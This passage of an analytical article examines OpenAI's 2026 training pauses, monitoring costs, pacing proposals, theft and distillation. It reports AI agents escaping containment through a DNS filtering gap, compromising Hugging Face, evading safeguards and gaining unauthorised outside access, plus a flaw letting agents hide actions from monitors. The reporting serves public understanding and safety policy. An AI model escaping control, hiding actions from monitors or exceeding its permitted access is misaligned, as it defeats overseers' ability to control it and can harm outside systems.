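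OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, while developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions.

Monitoring may be the larger burden because it continues after the pause ends. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the inference computing being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. This estimate covers only monitored inference, not all the company's computing, but reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference because the model has to make many attempts at each task so the developer can reward the good ones.

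Suppose a run would take 90 days, the company has no spare chips, and all the run's computing is monitored inference. The overhead extends the run to 108 days, or to 99 days if only half the computing is monitored inference. In the first case, the 18-day delay to a single run is longer than the two-week pause. This slower pace is probably better for safety than a sudden stoppage of the same length, because the company gets working oversight in return for the lost time. But a less careful rival can avoid the delay.

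### What has resumed

OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it had ended. The company later unveiled GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards. But in mid-August, a significant number of Astra and hacking-related workloads were still waiting for secure environments, and executives did not estimate the total delay.

On 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the model found a gap in the filtering of domain name lookups and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

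OpenAI responded with a broader pause that covered training, evaluation and any use of its most capable models with tools. It also abandoned the run that had produced the escaped model and planned to start again with more alignment training. This set that model back by the full length of the abandoned run. Evidently, either the August pause had been too short for the company to make its safeguards reliable, or the company had not known what to fix.

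During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed without internet access on 1 October, at most eleven days after the escape. The agents also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying bug in February without realising that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They did so after OpenAI told them, which made many other organisations safer.

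OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Because the problem lay in the model's behaviour, this delay provides little evidence about the effect of security incidents.

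| Trigger | What OpenAI halted | What happened next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Research use of leading models that could run code or reach the internet | Work resumed case by case under new controls | OpenAI |
| Intrusion and evidence about Astra | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | The shorter pause ended by 18 August; the large run was still on hold then | OpenAI |
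| Escape on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October | TechSpot and BNN Bloomberg |
| Alignment tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | Reuters; Mowshowitz's *AI #195* |

The status of the largest planned run is unclear. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that reinforcement learning and internal use of the leading models had restarted, but did not mention that run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses. Much of the oversight that came with the temporary halts has so far remained in place.

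### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

A week after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing the development of automated AI research, but it does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause, but did want the option of one.

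The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the names with LinkedIn staff numbers on the day of publication. By his count, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many of these signatories were senior. The count doesn't measure how many of the other employees disagreed with the letter.

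The intrusion helps explain the timing and probably some of the signatures, but the idea of a pause came earlier. In early June, before OpenAI's models had broken into anything, Anthropic called for AI companies to consider a coordinated, verifiable pause because AI might soon be able to build its own successors. Dawn (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted several well-funded companies to agree on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would oversee it.

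Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter far too mild. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he objected to its request for time to "develop security measures", because he expects human security measures to be useless once AI systems are improving themselves rapidly. His objection also applies to the second model, which assumes that more safety work is worthwhile. If Soares is right, a few extra months of better monitoring would do little, and only an agreement not to build such systems would help.

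State lawmakers Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on companies to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Wiener's office. The companies would negotiate the framework together, and independent third parties would verify it. The lawmakers cited reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards and compromised Hugging Face.

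Such a pact could change the first model considerably. If every leading developer slows by the same amount, a and b are equal and nobody's lead shrinks. But competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. An OpenAI employee who signed the letter mentioned antitrust problems, and TechSpot reported that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. A government could remove much of that risk by setting the rules itself, which may be one reason the letter was addressed to Washington.

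### Why rivals might not wait

No leading company stopped developing AI. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Some of Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. The two companies drew different conclusions from fairly similar incidents.

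Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if they became too capable for it to control. It loosened that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". According to Dawn, Anthropic would no longer hold back potentially dangerous AI if rivals were close to matching it. The change came five months before the Hugging Face intrusion, so competition can weaken a safety commitment without any attack.

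Anthropic's argument is strongest when the lead is short. A company two weeks ahead that pauses for a month loses its lead and delays the frontier by only two weeks. In June Anthropic made a similar point, saying that a pause by one laboratory would change the front-runner without starting the wider discussion Anthropic wanted. A company six months ahead that pauses for a month loses some of its advantage but nothing irreversible. A rule that lets a company continue whenever rivals are close will therefore permit the most speed when the race is tightest, which may also be when its staff are most tempted to skip tests.

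Commercial pressure also discourages waiting. The Next Web's article *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that OpenAI's restraint would last. Axios estimated that about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. American companies and officials also fear that Chinese developers would catch up if American developers slowed down alone. Freedman said that the length and strength of OpenAI's effort would depend on the market and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

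Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more hopeful. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or requirement, and needn't involve a fixed delay. This approach suits an incident like the September escape, where the time needed depended on what the tests found, but it also leaves a company a lot of freedom to decide that it has done enough.

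There is no clear evidence that rivals sped up because OpenAI paused. A speedup would be hard to detect, since companies rarely publish the dates of their training runs and rivals were already moving as fast as they thought they could. Government action makes the comparison harder still. During the same summer, American officials kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These actions delayed releases, but a company can often keep training while it waits for permission to sell.

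OpenAI has since asked for common rules. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. The summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind its competitors.

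The proposal would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help judge when a model has reached a threshold. It leaves open where the first threshold lies and what a developer must do to pass it. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That seems too harsh for a first proposal, but until somebody defines the thresholds, the proposal gives a company in a close race no reason to stop.

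### How theft shortens a lead

Theft can shorten the leader's advantage without delaying the leader at all. If copying saves the rival s months of work, the first model becomes

$$L_{\text{new}} = L - a + b - s$$

Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of a rival. If stolen work saves the rival two months and the leader loses one month improving its security, the lead falls to three months. A thief with a model's complete weights and enough chips to run it can close the gap on that model almost at once. But the thief still has to learn how to build the next model, so the gap may open again. Stolen training methods could be more valuable over time because they help with every later model.

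A rival can also narrow the gap by distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This requires only access to the stronger model, not a break-in. In September 2026, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models.

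Sources disagree about how much time distillation saves. Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, that an unnamed American official described distillation as Washington's main explanation for the shrinking gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official's government has an interest in emphasising foreign copying, while people close to the developers may want to emphasise the developers' skill. Neither account includes an estimate of the time saved, so a claim that distillation has shortened American companies' lead by a particular number of months would be a guess.

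If a leader expects rivals to copy its work, it may decide that caution is pointless because it will lose its lead anyway. Or it may decide to secure its current model before building the next one, since racing ahead brings less advantage if a rival can copy the result cheaply. Which response is more likely depends partly on how quickly security can improve. A company that can block most copying within a month has a good reason to pause development and do so. If full protection would take years, as SL5 might, the company will be tempted to keep racing while it builds that protection.

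Theft can also bring in more competitors. If the thief sells the stolen work to others, the two companies in the first model become three or four, and any agreement to slow down becomes harder to reach and verify.

### What secrecy does to outside safety research

The most obvious defence against copying is to restrict access to the models. A developer can limit accounts, hide a model's reasoning or keep its best models inside the company. Outside safety researchers then lose much of the same access and information as the people trying to copy the models.

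The work of outside reviewers is worth protecting. In a 2026 pilot review of OpenAI's internal system, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, but neither organisation had verified this. If OpenAI had kept outsiders away to protect its secrets, its monitoring might still have had a gap that its own staff had missed.

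Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that outside researchers do one fifth as much useful safety work on a company's models as its own safety team. If the company locks them out for six months after an attack, safety research loses the equivalent of 1.2 months of the internal team's work, nearly five times the 0.25 months gained during the two-week halt in the second model.

There is little evidence that researchers were locked out. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* says some researchers reported losing access under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for approved security work. It doesn't establish how many lost access, for how long, or whether this hindered any safety research.

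OpenAI has also given some outsiders more access. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's model alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under arrangements that cover conflicts of interest, disputes, and when they may publish. This could let a few specialists examine what outsiders can't study through an ordinary account, without OpenAI having to send the model weights anywhere.

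Access limited to chosen organisations can't fully replace open access. A researcher at a small university that wasn't chosen gets nothing from it, and other scientists may be unable to repeat an experiment done in a secure room. The company also helps decide who gets access. Publication rules are particularly important, because a delay of a few weeks can give engineers time to fix a flaw, whereas a right to block publication would let the company hide it.

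The incidents of 2026 also made OpenAI more open in some ways. While reviewing its models' past activity, it told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, and it began publishing reports on individual cases. Some of these warnings came late. In June, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, but OpenAI did not notify the authorities until September. During those months, other developers could not learn from the case or check whether their own agents had done the same.
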